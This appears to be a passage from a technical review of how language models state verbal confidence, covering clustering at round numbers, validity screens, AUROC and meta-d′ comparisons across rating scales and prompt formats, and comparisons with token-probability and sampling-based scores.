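In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered the hypotheses and analysis and tested seven smaller models on 524 trivia questions at temperature zero. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters and included versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. The prompt was minimal: "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." Cacioli predicted that, on average, more than 60 percent of answers would have a confidence of 95 or higher. The average was 91.7 percent, and individual models ranged from 72.4 to 96.8 percent.

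Cacioli treats this as a validity problem, to be checked before calibration, and applies a screen adapted from clinical personality tests. The screen splits the stated values at 50. A model fails immediately if it uses fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95 percent of its answers fall on the same side of the split. One later check fails a model if at least 95 percent of its wrong answers are at 50 or above. All seven models failed, and two of them, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never went below 50. Cacioli describes their output as a constant, but a constant would have an AUROC of 0.5, and the lowest among the seven models was 0.527.

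The highest figure was 0.683, for Llama 3.1 8B. Cacioli argues that such figures do not make the confidence scores usable, because they depend on the 3 to 13 percent of answers scored below the ceiling, and no system can act on a signal that is identical for 97 percent of its inputs.

How far this is true depends on the error rate. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of its answers right and gives the same top value to all but 3 percent of its answers, and those 3 percent are all wrong. They are well worth checking, but they contain only a tenth of the mistakes, and the AUROC is 0.55. If the group were 13 percent of the answers, again all wrong, it would contain more than two fifths of the mistakes, and the AUROC would be 0.72. Cacioli's range of 3 to 13 percent also omits the model with 72.4 percent of its answers at the ceiling, which leaves more than a quarter of its answers below the ceiling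 to rank. The ceiling covers everything from 95 to 100, so differences within it may also contribute to the AUROC.

The split at 50 is harder to defend. A model that gave 95 to every correct answer and 60, 65 or 70 to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but fail the screen. To support the screen, Cacioli cites earlier work in which models that failed it had an average AUROC of 0.357, compared with 0.624 for those that passed. All seven models that failed in the trivia study had AUROCs well above 0.357, and the best of them exceeded 0.624.

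Small reasoning models show much the same pattern. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of training problems, before any calibration training. Fewer than 5 percent of the replies had a confidence below 0.5, so the models would fail Cacioli's screen. Confidence in the wrong answers was also concentrated on a few high values, which is a more serious problem for discrimination. Because the replies were sampled, the clustering is not just an effect of always taking the most probable token. Wang and colleagues studied this distribution because calibration training starts from it, and they found that such training left it concentrated.

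### Leading models of late 2026

Newer models do not all cluster near the top of the scale. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models decades of raw satellite data and asked about changes in forests, lakes, towns and snow cover. The models wrote and ran their own analysis code, then submitted an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. Each model attempted 226 questions three times. The table shows seven of the twelve models and leaves out replies that the evidence was insufficient.

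| Model | Answers at 0.9 or above | Accuracy of these | Answers below 0.7 | Accuracy of these | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 69.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 37.4% | 79.0% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36.5% | 99.5% | 11.7% | 67.2% | 0.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 98.9% | 5.6% | 81.8% | 0.78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.4% | 84.8% | 2.9% | 57.9% | 0.70 |
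| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 97.6% | 4.3% | 80.8% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.67 |

Across all twelve models, the share of answers given a confidence of 0.9 or above is only weakly related to AUROC, with a rank correlation of about −0.1. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely gave a confidence that high, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so for more than half of its answers, yet the two have the same AUROC. Claude Opus 5.5 was underconfident, since even its answers below 0.7 were right 79 percent of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Kimi K2.5 both have an AUROC of 0.70, although Claude Haiku 5.5 put 0.7 percent of its answers at 0.9 or above and Kimi K2.5 put 52.4 percent there. GPT-6.1 Sol would fail Cacioli's screen because more than 95 percent of its answers are at 0.7 or higher, but its AUROC is higher than that of most of the other models.

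Zhang and colleagues report confidence in bands rather than as distinct values, so Opus 5.5 may also be using a short list of numbers, but lower ones. The task may also have lowered confidence. All twelve models stated less confidence on questions that required mapping a change from images than on questions they could compute directly from the data, though by very different amounts. Average confidence fell by 0.11 for GPT-6 Sol and by only 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash, although accuracy fell by 13.5 points for GPT-6 Sol and 25.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

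A smaller test found stated confidence more concentrated near the top of the scale. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a collection of financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated confidence of 90 or more on all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5, and got 82.9 percent right. Claude Fable 5 stated 90 or more on 97 of its 123 answers. It got 95 percent of those right, compared with 65 percent of the 20 answers it rated between 80 and 89.

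When Sánchez mixed the relevant documents with many irrelevant ones, GPT-5.6-sol gave five answers a confidence below 90, and four of them were wrong. But 22 of its 118 answers at 90 or above were also wrong, so only 4 of its 26 mistakes had a confidence below 90, which is the situation Cacioli describes. The real number of confident mistakes is probably smaller, because Sánchez's audit found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers over details such as date format.

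### Whether more values mean better discrimination

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) directly tests whether the number of confidence levels a model uses is a guide to discrimination. Three small models read short conversations from Khan Academy mathematics tests, in which students explain their reasoning to a chatbot. The models decided whether each student had met a marking criterion, making 2,100 decisions in all. After each decision, the model answered the question "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" on a scale from 0 to 100. A decision counted as correct if it matched the majority of three expert markers.

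| Model | Number of levels | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 36 | 88.2% | 0.073 | 0.757 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 91.7% | 0.042 | 0.857 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 89.5% | 0.097 | 0.678 |

GPT-5.4-nano used almost three times as many values as Claude Haiku 4.5, but its AUROC was 0.10 lower. Its confidence also had the largest variance of the three models, so the extra values were not just a few isolated answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put 87 percent of its decisions at 99 or 100 and had the lowest AUROC, 0.678, though this was still well above chance. Having only three values does not by itself explain that result, since the forecaster in the four-group example reached 0.74 with two well-placed values.

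Every model's average confidence was lower on the tenth of decisions where the three expert markers disagreed than on the unanimous ones: 83.3 versus 90.9 for Haiku, 76.9 versus 82.4 for GPT-5.4-nano, and 98.0 versus 99.4 for Flash-Lite. In standard deviations of each model's scores, these gaps are 1.16, 0.69 and 0.53. GPT-5.4-nano used twelve times as many distinct values as Flash-Lite, but its confidence distinguished split decisions from unanimous ones only slightly better.

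Burleigh writes that the data cannot separate spread from discrimination, because the models that discriminated poorly also lacked spread. That is true of Flash-Lite, but GPT-5.4-nano discriminated poorly without lacking spread. Three models are too few to establish that spread and discrimination are unrelated.

Dai and Wang's results give more support to the idea that clustering hurts discrimination. In their table, the two models with the fewest confidence levels have the lowest AUROCs, and the rank correlation across the six models is about 0.7. With only six models, this could easily be chance, and those two AUROCs are the ones that conflict with the other figures. The relationship is also imperfect, since Llama 4 Maverick has the most levels but GPT-5.2 has the best AUROC.

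Counts from different studies are not directly comparable either. The number of levels can only go up as a researcher asks more questions, and one answer at 37 adds as much to the count as a thousand at 95. Burleigh also ran the models at temperature 1, which produces rare values that would seldom appear at temperature 0. Concentration is less sensitive to rare values, but it can predict AUROC just as poorly, as the satellite results show.

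### What a count cannot show

Suppose a model states a confidence of 95 for 500 answers, and 425 of them are right. The model's internal state might distinguish 300 nearly certain answers from 200 doubtful ones, but that difference might be lost when the model writes the number. Or the model might have no internal information that distinguishes the 500 answers. The number of levels, the concentration, the accuracy at 95 and the AUROC would be the same in both cases. A better prompt or a finer scale could help only in the first case.

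Cacioli takes the first view of the seven small models, concluding that they have information about individual questions that is lost in their stated confidence. The models' average confidence in a question tracked its difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.50. But that average is computed from the stated values, so the correlation shows that those values contain some of the information, in small differences that become visible when averaged over seven models. It does not show how much more information any one model had.

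*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B stated as few as eight different confidence values on a dataset, while a score computed from the probabilities of the digits took at least 630. Most of those extra values could still be noise, so researchers have to compare how well the two scores separate correct from incorrect answers on the same set.

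## Experiments that change the scale and the wording

Researchers can keep the model and the questions the same and change only how they ask for confidence, to test whether the usual answers of 90, 95 and 100 leave out information that the model has.

Dai and Wang ran the most systematic experiment of this kind, on the six models and three datasets described above. They changed the number of steps on the scale, raised its lower end, and tried ranges with odd limits such as 3–38. The lowest and highest numbers had the same meanings in every version. They then rescaled all answers to a range of 0 to 1. They compared the scales mainly using meta-d′/d′, a ratio from psychology, and the comparison depends heavily on how they calculated it.

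### d′ and meta-d′

Both quantities come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks with two possible answers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, apply it to language models, for example when a model decides whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence. This evidence varies from sentence to sentence along a normal curve, with a higher average for positive sentences than for negative ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate (the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive) and the false-alarm rate (the share of negative sentences that it calls positive):

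$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model with a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent has a d′ of about 1 − (−1), or 2.

Meta-d′ describes the confidence ratings in the same units as d′. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, which uses all its evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce the model's ratings. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.75, which means that the ratings reflect only part of the evidence behind the answers. The standard method calculates d′ from the answers, then finds the meta-d′ that makes the pattern of ratings across every level of the confidence scale most likely.

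The ratio divides by d′ because an easy task provides more evidence to base confidence on, which tends to raise AUROC even if the model is no better at using that evidence. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9 across the nine model-task combinations. The ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, and in one comparison it ranked two models in the opposite order from AUROC.

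### The number of steps

Dai and Wang compared five scales that all started at zero. For this part they added a seventh model, Llama 3 8B. The averages below cover all seven.

| Scale | Possible values | Average meta-d′ | Average ratio | Ratio for GPT-5.2 | Ratio for Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0–10 | 11 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0–20 | 21 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
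| 0–50 | 51 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

Every model had its highest ratio on the 0–20 scale, and each improvement over the 0–100 scale was statistically significant. The advantage also held when the prompt changed. GPT-5.2's gain on MMLU stayed at 0.03 with either an instruction to act as a calibrated forecaster or a reversed scale, where the lowest number meant certainty.

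The peak is surprising because the 21 values on a 0–20 scale correspond to the multiples of five on a 0–100 scale. Those multiples already made up 89 to 97 percent of the models' answers, so the shorter scale removes only values the models rarely used. Any benefit must come from the models distributing their answers differently over the same 21 levels.

The models' answers seem to be more spread out on the 0–20 scale. On MMLU, Dai and Wang report an entropy of 2.85 bits for GPT-5.2 on this scale, about the same as using seven values equally often, compared with 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale. Like the other reported entropies, the 1.48 figure is too low and should be at least 1.9 bits, but the increase is still large. This increase does not show that the newly separated answers differ in accuracy.

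### Testing the 0–20 result

None of the three datasets is a two-choice task. MMLU questions have four options, for example, and GSM8K problems require a number. The formulas in Dai and Wang's paper therefore take both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence scores. They call an answer high-confidence if its rescaled confidence $c$ is above a threshold $t$, and then calculate

$$z\bigl(P(c>t \mid \text{right})\bigr) - z\bigl(P(c>t \mid \text{wrong})\bigr).$$

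The threshold for meta-d′ is 0.9 or 0.95. The threshold for d′ is "the model's own Type-1 decision criterion", and the paper gives no value for it. If the two thresholds were the same, the ratio would be 1 for every model, however poor its confidence. As written, the ratio compares the confidence scores with themselves at two thresholds and is a poor measure of how much of the available evidence the scores use.

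In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) raises the same objection to an earlier version of his own paper. He had applied meta-d′ to open-ended trivia questions, treating right and wrong as the two alternatives and token probability as the confidence. Meta-d′ and d′ then both came from one table of confidence against correctness, which holds their ratio near 1. The remaining variation followed the shape of the confidence distributions (rank correlation 0.95), so he replaced the ratio with a measure of information. Servajean and Servajean accept that answers can be relabeled as right or wrong in this way, but warn that the theory's assumptions may then fail.

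For Llama 4 Scout, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ rises from 0.76 on the 0–100 scale to 0.83 on the 0–20 scale, while meta-d′ rises only from 1.52 to 1.55. These figures imply that d′ fell from 2.00 to 1.87, so most of the rise in the ratio comes from the lower d′. Scout's accuracy was nearly the same on both scales (72.0 and 72.6 percent), so d′ should hardly have changed if it measured performance on the questions. The implied d′ is stable for GPT-5.2 and three other models, so a lower d′ does not explain the whole effect.

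A fixed threshold for high confidence also corresponds to different strengths of belief on different scales. Suppose a model has an exact belief about each answer and rounds it to the nearest step on the scale. The table shows which stated values would count as high confidence and how strong the model's belief would have to be to produce them.

| Scale | Values above 0.9 | Lowest belief included | Values above 0.95 | Lowest belief included |
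|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 90% | 5 | 90% |
| 0–10 | 10 | 95% | 10 | 95% |
| 0–20 | 19–20 | 92.5% | 20 | 97.5% |
| 0–50 | 46–50 | 91% | 48–50 | 95% |
| 0–100 | 91–100 | 90.5% | 96–100 | 95.5% |

On the two shortest scales, only the top value counts as high, so 9 out of 10 is grouped with 2 out of 10. This may partly explain the poor results on the 0–5 scale. With the 0.95 threshold, the 0–20 scale has the strictest cutoff of the five. Dai and Wang's tables give one figure for each model and scale but don't identify the threshold used.

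Moving the cut can change meta-d′ even when the scores stay the same. For the calibrated four-value forecaster in the theoretical example, meta-d′ is 1.32 with the cut between 0.95 and 0.85, 1.33 with it between 0.85 and 0.65, and 1.25 with it between 0.65 and 0.35. The gap between the last two, 0.08, is as large as the average difference in meta-d′ between the 0–20 and 0–100 scales. The cut would not matter if the evidence followed the normal curves that the theory assumes, but stated confidence clustered on a few values is far from normal.

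AUROC would avoid these difficulties, because it uses every confidence threshold. Meta-d′ is usually preferred because tasks differ in difficulty, but that reason hardly applies when the same model answers the same questions with nearly the same accuracy. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models (2026)* gives a further reason to check the results with AUROC. It reports that changing the format of quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, left the ranking of subject areas by AUROC unchanged (a rank correlation of 1.00), while the rankings by meta-d′/d′ were uncorrelated (0.00).

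Dai and Wang report AUROC only for the 0–100 scale and leave an analysis over all thresholds to future work. Calculating AUROC for the other scales would need no new model answers. Measuring resolution too would help to interpret any difference between scales. If the 0–20 scale raised AUROC but not resolution, it would probably be merging levels that were in the wrong order. If it raised both, the model would be sorting its answers into more informative groups. The resolution estimates would need correcting for the number of levels.

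The 0–20 scale also had the lowest ECE for every model, but much of the difference depends on how the answers are binned. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. For Llama 4 Maverick, the same change of bins shrank the 0–20 scale's advantage from 0.033 to 0.003.

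Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with stated confidence. The closest study is of models that grade text. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models agreed with the students most on 0–5, which was the worst scale in the confidence comparison, and least on 0–10. Li and colleagues did not try 0–20, and they allowed fractions, so their scales differed in range but not strictly in the number of steps. Their result doesn't support the idea that about twenty steps suit language models in general.

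A 0–20 scale is still unlikely to hurt discrimination, since rounding well-spread confidence scores to the nearest 5 points reduces it very little. It is not yet clear whether the scale helps.

### Raised lower ends

Dai and Wang next kept 100 as the top of the scale and raised the bottom. Averaged over the six main models, the ratio was 0.77 on the standard scale, 0.76 on 20–100, 0.68 on 40–100 and 0.58 on 60–100. Every model did significantly worse on the 60–100 scale. GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69, and its ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

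On the 60–100 scale, the models' confidence values clustered near the top. A model that followed the instruction would have moved its doubtful answers down towards 60, which means no confidence on this scale. The middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's values covered about 12 points on the standard scale but only about 3 on the 60–100 scale. For Qwen3-30B, the span shrank from about 8 points to little more than 1.

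The threshold may account for part of the measured loss here too. On a 60–100 scale, 0.9 of the range is 96, so an answer of 95, which counted as high on the standard scale, now counts as low. But the raw answers are crowded whatever the threshold. Values in a narrow span can sort answers well, as the forecaster's four values between 0.90 and 0.99 did, but this is much harder within 3 points for models that mostly output multiples of five. The loss at 60–100 is therefore more convincing than the gain at 0–20.

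### Irregular ranges

Dai and Wang tested whether models choose round numbers only because the scale is a percentage. If so, the preference should weaken on other scales, so they used ranges whose limits were not round. The averages below again cover the six main models. About a fifth of the whole numbers in each range are multiples of five.

| Range | Average ratio | Answers at multiples of five | Answers clearly out of range |
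|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 0.77 | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| 0–97 | 0.75 | 89.7% | 0.7% |
| 0–73 | 0.70 | 77.7% | 3.5% |
| 3–38 | 0.57 | 62.7% | 15.2% |

The models still favored multiples of five, but less strongly. Even on the 3–38 scale, they output these numbers about three times as often as they would if their answers were spread evenly. The ranges 14–86 and 7–79, which are about as wide as 0–73, gave similar results.

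On the 3–38 scale, the share of answers outside the range ranged from 8.6 percent for GPT-5.2 to 21.2 percent for Qwen3-30B. These figures are too low, because Dai and Wang counted only answers that missed the scale by more than 5 percent of its width. An answer of 75 on the 0–73 scale, or 80 on 7–79, did not count as a violation, even though a model that overshoots would be most likely to give those round numbers. A developer who wants an unusual scale would have to check for out-of-range answers and decide what to do with them. The models may also have misinterpreted the numbers, which would lower the ratio for reasons unrelated to rounding.

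Moving the upper limit from 100 to 97 lowered the ratio by 0.02 for all six models. Dai and Wang conclude that 100 is an especially strong anchor. That may be true, but the change also moves common answers across the threshold. An answer of 90 equals 0.9 on a 0–100 scale but exceeds it on a 0–97 scale, and the same is true of 95 and the 0.95 threshold. Four of the six models answer 90 or 95 most often, so the ratio could change even if every stated number stayed the same.

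### Words, letters and decisions

Replacing numbers with phrases such as "fairly certain" might avoid clustering, since the model can no longer default to round numbers. It also leaves fewer confidence levels, usually between five and ten. In theory, this need not reduce discrimination much if the answers are spread well over the labels.

In machine translation, verbal labels improved calibration for both models tested but error detection for only one. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* reports an experiment in which the models rated each word of a translation, either with a number from 0 to 1 or with one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The researchers assigned the labels evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. With labels, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for Aya23 and from 0.24 to 0.09 for Llama3-70B. The F1 score for finding mistranslated words, which balances missed errors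 against false alarms, fell from 0.13 to 0.10 for Aya23 and rose from 0.16 to 0.17 for Llama3-70B. The calibration gain depends partly on the values the researchers chose for the labels, but the ranking of the translated words by confidence does not.

Cacioli tested whether the seven small models that had failed his screen with percentages would still fail it with categories. The models chose from ten classes, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". He predicted that at least two models would stop failing. None did, but mainly because the new prompt disrupted the task itself. Five models that had answered most trivia questions correctly when asked for a percentage now got between 0.2 and 4.2 percent right. Llama 3.1 8B kept an accuracy of 65 percent, but only on the 31 percent of its replies that Cacioli's program could read.

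The wording of the prompt probably explains this. The instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above", without reasoning or explanation, came before the model had answered anything, so many models may have output only a class and no answer. The experiment shows that a format can ruin the answers as well as the confidence ratings, but it does not show whether words would work better than numbers in these models. Cacioli notes that a simpler set of categories might have avoided the failure.

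In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg asked whether different formats for expressing confidence measure the same thing. They gave five Qwen2.5 models the same factual and mathematical questions in each of three formats. The models stated an integer from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero.

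If the integers, the labels and the decision to pass all reflected one underlying confidence, a question that ranked high in one format should rank high in the others. Ghosh and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 for each pair. They found 0.13 between integers and labels, −0.07 between integers and the decision to pass, and 0.25 between labels and the decision.

Clustering explains some of this, but not all of it. The models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of the 15,000 integer answers, so there was little ranking to compare with another format's. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8 percent of the questions where they had stated at least 90. Either the stated numbers did not represent the confidence behind the decision, or the models did not apply the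 scoring rule consistently. In both cases, a developer who chose a threshold using one format could not assume that it would work for another.

The study's one base model, which had no instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests), used essentially two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea". So a model can use few confidence levels even when the scale has no round numbers and the model has had no instruction tuning.

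### Descriptions, examples and reasoning

A longer prompt can explain to the model what the confidence should mean, show it examples or ask it for alternative answers first. Yang and colleagues compared 17 prompts on ten datasets with eleven models, including Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and GPT-4o. They first posted the work in December 2024, so its models are now old, but few later studies vary the wording as widely.

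The researchers asked for confidence as a percentage, a decimal, one of five letters from E to A, or one of five phrases from "very low" to "very high". Besides ECE and the number of distinct values, they measured the variance of the values, because it equals resolution when a model is perfectly calibrated. Most of the models were overconfident, so a prompt could raise the variance without helping to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The separate resolution figures are therefore needed to judge discrimination.

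The best prompt depended on the size of the model. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters benefited most from simply being asked for "the probability that your answer is correct" instead of a confidence score. More complicated prompts made their scores worse. Larger models did best with a prompt that combined the probability wording, a description of possible sources of uncertainty and five worked examples. With this prompt, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. For GPT-4o, the prompt also visibly separated the confidence of right and wrong answers. Across all the models, however, stated confidence stayed heavily concentrated, and even the combined prompt raised resolution only slightly.

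A model may copy the confidence values in worked examples. The five examples had values of 47, 89, 77, 24 and 8 percent, none of them a multiple of five. Yang and colleagues discarded every reply that repeated one of these values, because copying would have made the output look more varied. This removed a large share of the replies from the smallest model, which had 2 billion parameters. Even after this filtering, an example at 89 might prompt a model to output 88 or 91 without helping it distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

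Asking for four ranked guesses, each with its own probability, also helped the larger models and hurt the smaller ones. A model that has to name alternatives may assign less probability to its first choice, which would reduce overconfidence. That fits the earlier result for GPT-3.5, where four guesses cut ECE sharply but hardly improved selective prediction, as would happen if confidence fell on every question.

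Reasoning before the rating does not reliably spread the confidence values out, although it gives a model more text on which to base them. In Dai and Wang's experiment, only the mathematics prompt asked for a step-by-step solution, and all six models gave more concentrated values on those problems than on either of the other datasets. For GPT-5.2, the three most common values accounted for 85.8 percent of the answers in mathematics, 83.2 percent on MMLU and 81.5 percent on TruthfulQA. The datasets also differ in subject, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. However, GPT-5.2 was less accurate in mathematics than on MMLU, so higher accuracy cannot explain why its confidence was more concentrated in mathematics.

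How long a model reasons may be more informative than whether it reasons. Cacioli found that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, stated lower confidence after longer reasoning, with a rank correlation of −0.41. Controlling for question difficulty weakened the correlation only to −0.36. He measured difficulty across all his models, so some questions may still have been harder for this one. The model may have used signs of trouble in its reasoning when it rated the answer, or hard questions may only have led to both longer reasoning and lower ratings.

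### Why round numbers win

Token selection could cause the clustering, because at temperature zero even a slight advantage for 95 over 94 would produce 95 every time. To check this, Dai and Wang looked at the probabilities of the leading candidates for the confidence number in two open models. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five had 92.4 percent of the probability for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1 percent for Qwen3-235B. On the 0–20 scale, the shares were 67.3 and 69.8 percent. Multiples of five therefore have a large advantage before any token is chosen.

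Sampling at a higher temperature confirms this. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the share of multiples of five in Maverick's confidence ratings on MMLU only from 88.7 to 81.4 percent on the 0–100 scale, and from 57.4 to 49.1 percent on the 0–20 scale. The difference in meta-d′/d′ between the scales stayed at 0.07.

The 0–20 results suggest that GPT-5.2's answers cluster partly on round numerals themselves, and not only on familiar probabilities. The multiples of five on that scale are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, which stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. GPT-5.2 chose one of them in 61 percent of its MMLU answers. On the 0–100 scale, it had given 95 percent confidence to 41 percent of the same questions, and 95 percent corresponds to 19 on the 0–20 scale. If it had converted its percentages exactly, at most 59 percent of its answers could have been multiples of five. At least a few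 of the 95s must therefore have become a rounder number that stands for a different probability.

Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how common round numbers are in training text. Their data fit this explanation, but they did not count numbers in any training text. They found correlations above 0.9 between the probability models assigned to multiples of five and the share of answers that were multiples of five. This is expected, because the answers come from those probabilities, and it does not show where the probabilities came from.

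How often numbers appear in text does affect how models handle them. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts (2024)* tested models on prompts that each contained two numbers, and estimated how common the numbers were from a public collection of text with 3 trillion tokens. For almost all models, the gap in frequency between the two numbers correlated with how well the model's probabilities fitted the prompt. A larger gap went with worse calibration in base models but better calibration in instruction-tuned ones, so later training can change the effect of frequency.

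A stronger objection comes from a task in which models avoid round numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models for a random integer between 1 and a limit of up to 100, and calculated the probability of every possible answer from the models' token probabilities instead of collecting samples. With the two ends of the range left out, base models gave multiples of ten between 0.92 and 1.12 times their fair share of the probability, while instruction-tuned models gave them at most 0.12 times. When the limit was 30 and the reply had to begin with "Answer:", one tuned model put nearly all its probability on 17.

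The frequency of round numbers in training text cannot be the whole explanation for why models favor them. If it were, the base models should have favored them here too, and the tuned models, which are the kind that people ask for confidence, should not have tended to avoid them. The purpose of the number matters, and a model may have learned that people give round numbers when they estimate and odd-looking ones when they want to seem random. A model could learn to estimate in round numbers from text like the forecasts in Friedman and colleagues' study, where volunteers chose multiples of ten about half the time.

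This version attributes the preference for certain numbers to how often they follow particular words in training text, rather than how often they appear overall. It would account for 95, which is hardly one of the most common numbers in ordinary writing but is a natural choice when stating confidence. It accounts less well for the 0–20 and 3–38 scales, because people rarely state their confidence on them. Instruction tuning may also strengthen the preference, as it strengthened the avoidance of round numbers in Ansari's task. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by taking a model with public training text, counting the numbers that follow expressions of confidence in that text, and comparing them with the model's outputs before and after instruction tuning.

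## Comparisons with token probabilities and repeated sampling

A new prompt changes only the model's verbal confidence. Researchers can also score the same answers using token probabilities or repeated sampling, then check whether less clustered scores better separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Three scores for 842 questions

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg compared three confidence scores on 842 questions about facts and mathematics. For the first, small Qwen2.5 models rated their answers with one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". For the second, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much the answers agreed. The third came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, before the model had written anything.

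| Score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement of ten answers | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The stated labels have the lowest ECE, but their resolution (the variance of accuracy between confidence levels) is only half that of sampling agreement. They also have the worst Brier score, because the three confidence scores differ much more in resolution than in reliability.

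Ghosh and colleagues obtained the low ECE by converting the labels to probabilities and recalibrating every score separately for each combination of model and dataset, so it does not show that the models knew their chances of being right. The models answered only 28 percent of these questions correctly, but usually stated a confidence of 90 or more when asked for a number instead of a label.

Recalibration turns an uninformative label into a value near the average accuracy. Suppose a model calls 80 answers "certain" and gets 24 of them right, and calls 20 answers "fairly confident" and gets 4 right. The calibration map replaces the labels with their observed accuracies, 0.30 and 0.20, so ECE is zero. But both values are close to the overall accuracy of 0.28, so resolution is only 0.0016. Similarly, in nine of the study's ten combinations of model and dataset, no recalibrated label exceeded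 0.50.

The separate recalibration also inflates the resolution figures. A score that gave every question the average accuracy for its model and dataset would have some resolution on the pooled questions, because it would separate easy datasets from hard ones. This is mostly why the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after recalibration. The inflation affects all three scores, so within a single dataset the advantage of sampling agreement over the labels is probably more than twofold. Sampling noise cannot explain the gap either, because the upward bias in measured resolution is below 0.003 with ten bins and 842 questions.

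The study covers only one family of small models, and sampling agreement required about ten times as much computing as a single answer. The probe's result is harder to interpret because the researchers trained it to predict whether the ten answers would disagree, not whether the model's answer was right. For factual questions, a classifier given only the question's words often predicted this disagreement about as well as a probe of the early layers.

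### A continuous score can sort worse

A score with no clustering can do worse than stated confidence on classification, so having few levels may not fully explain why stated confidence loses in the ranking above. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B classify about 17,700 texts from four datasets by the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of questions and the relevance of Amazon products to a search. The table shows averages over the datasets, with cost relative to asking for a label alone.

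| Score | Share of answers on the five most common values | AUROC | AUROC with reasoning on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 0% | 0.623 | 0.529 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.661 | 0.659 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, with two guesses requested | 93% | 0.689 | 0.682 | 2.3 |
| Average of four stated values | 45% | 0.678 | 0.688 | 6.8 |
| Agreement of four answers | 100% | 0.573 | 0.622 | 4.0 |

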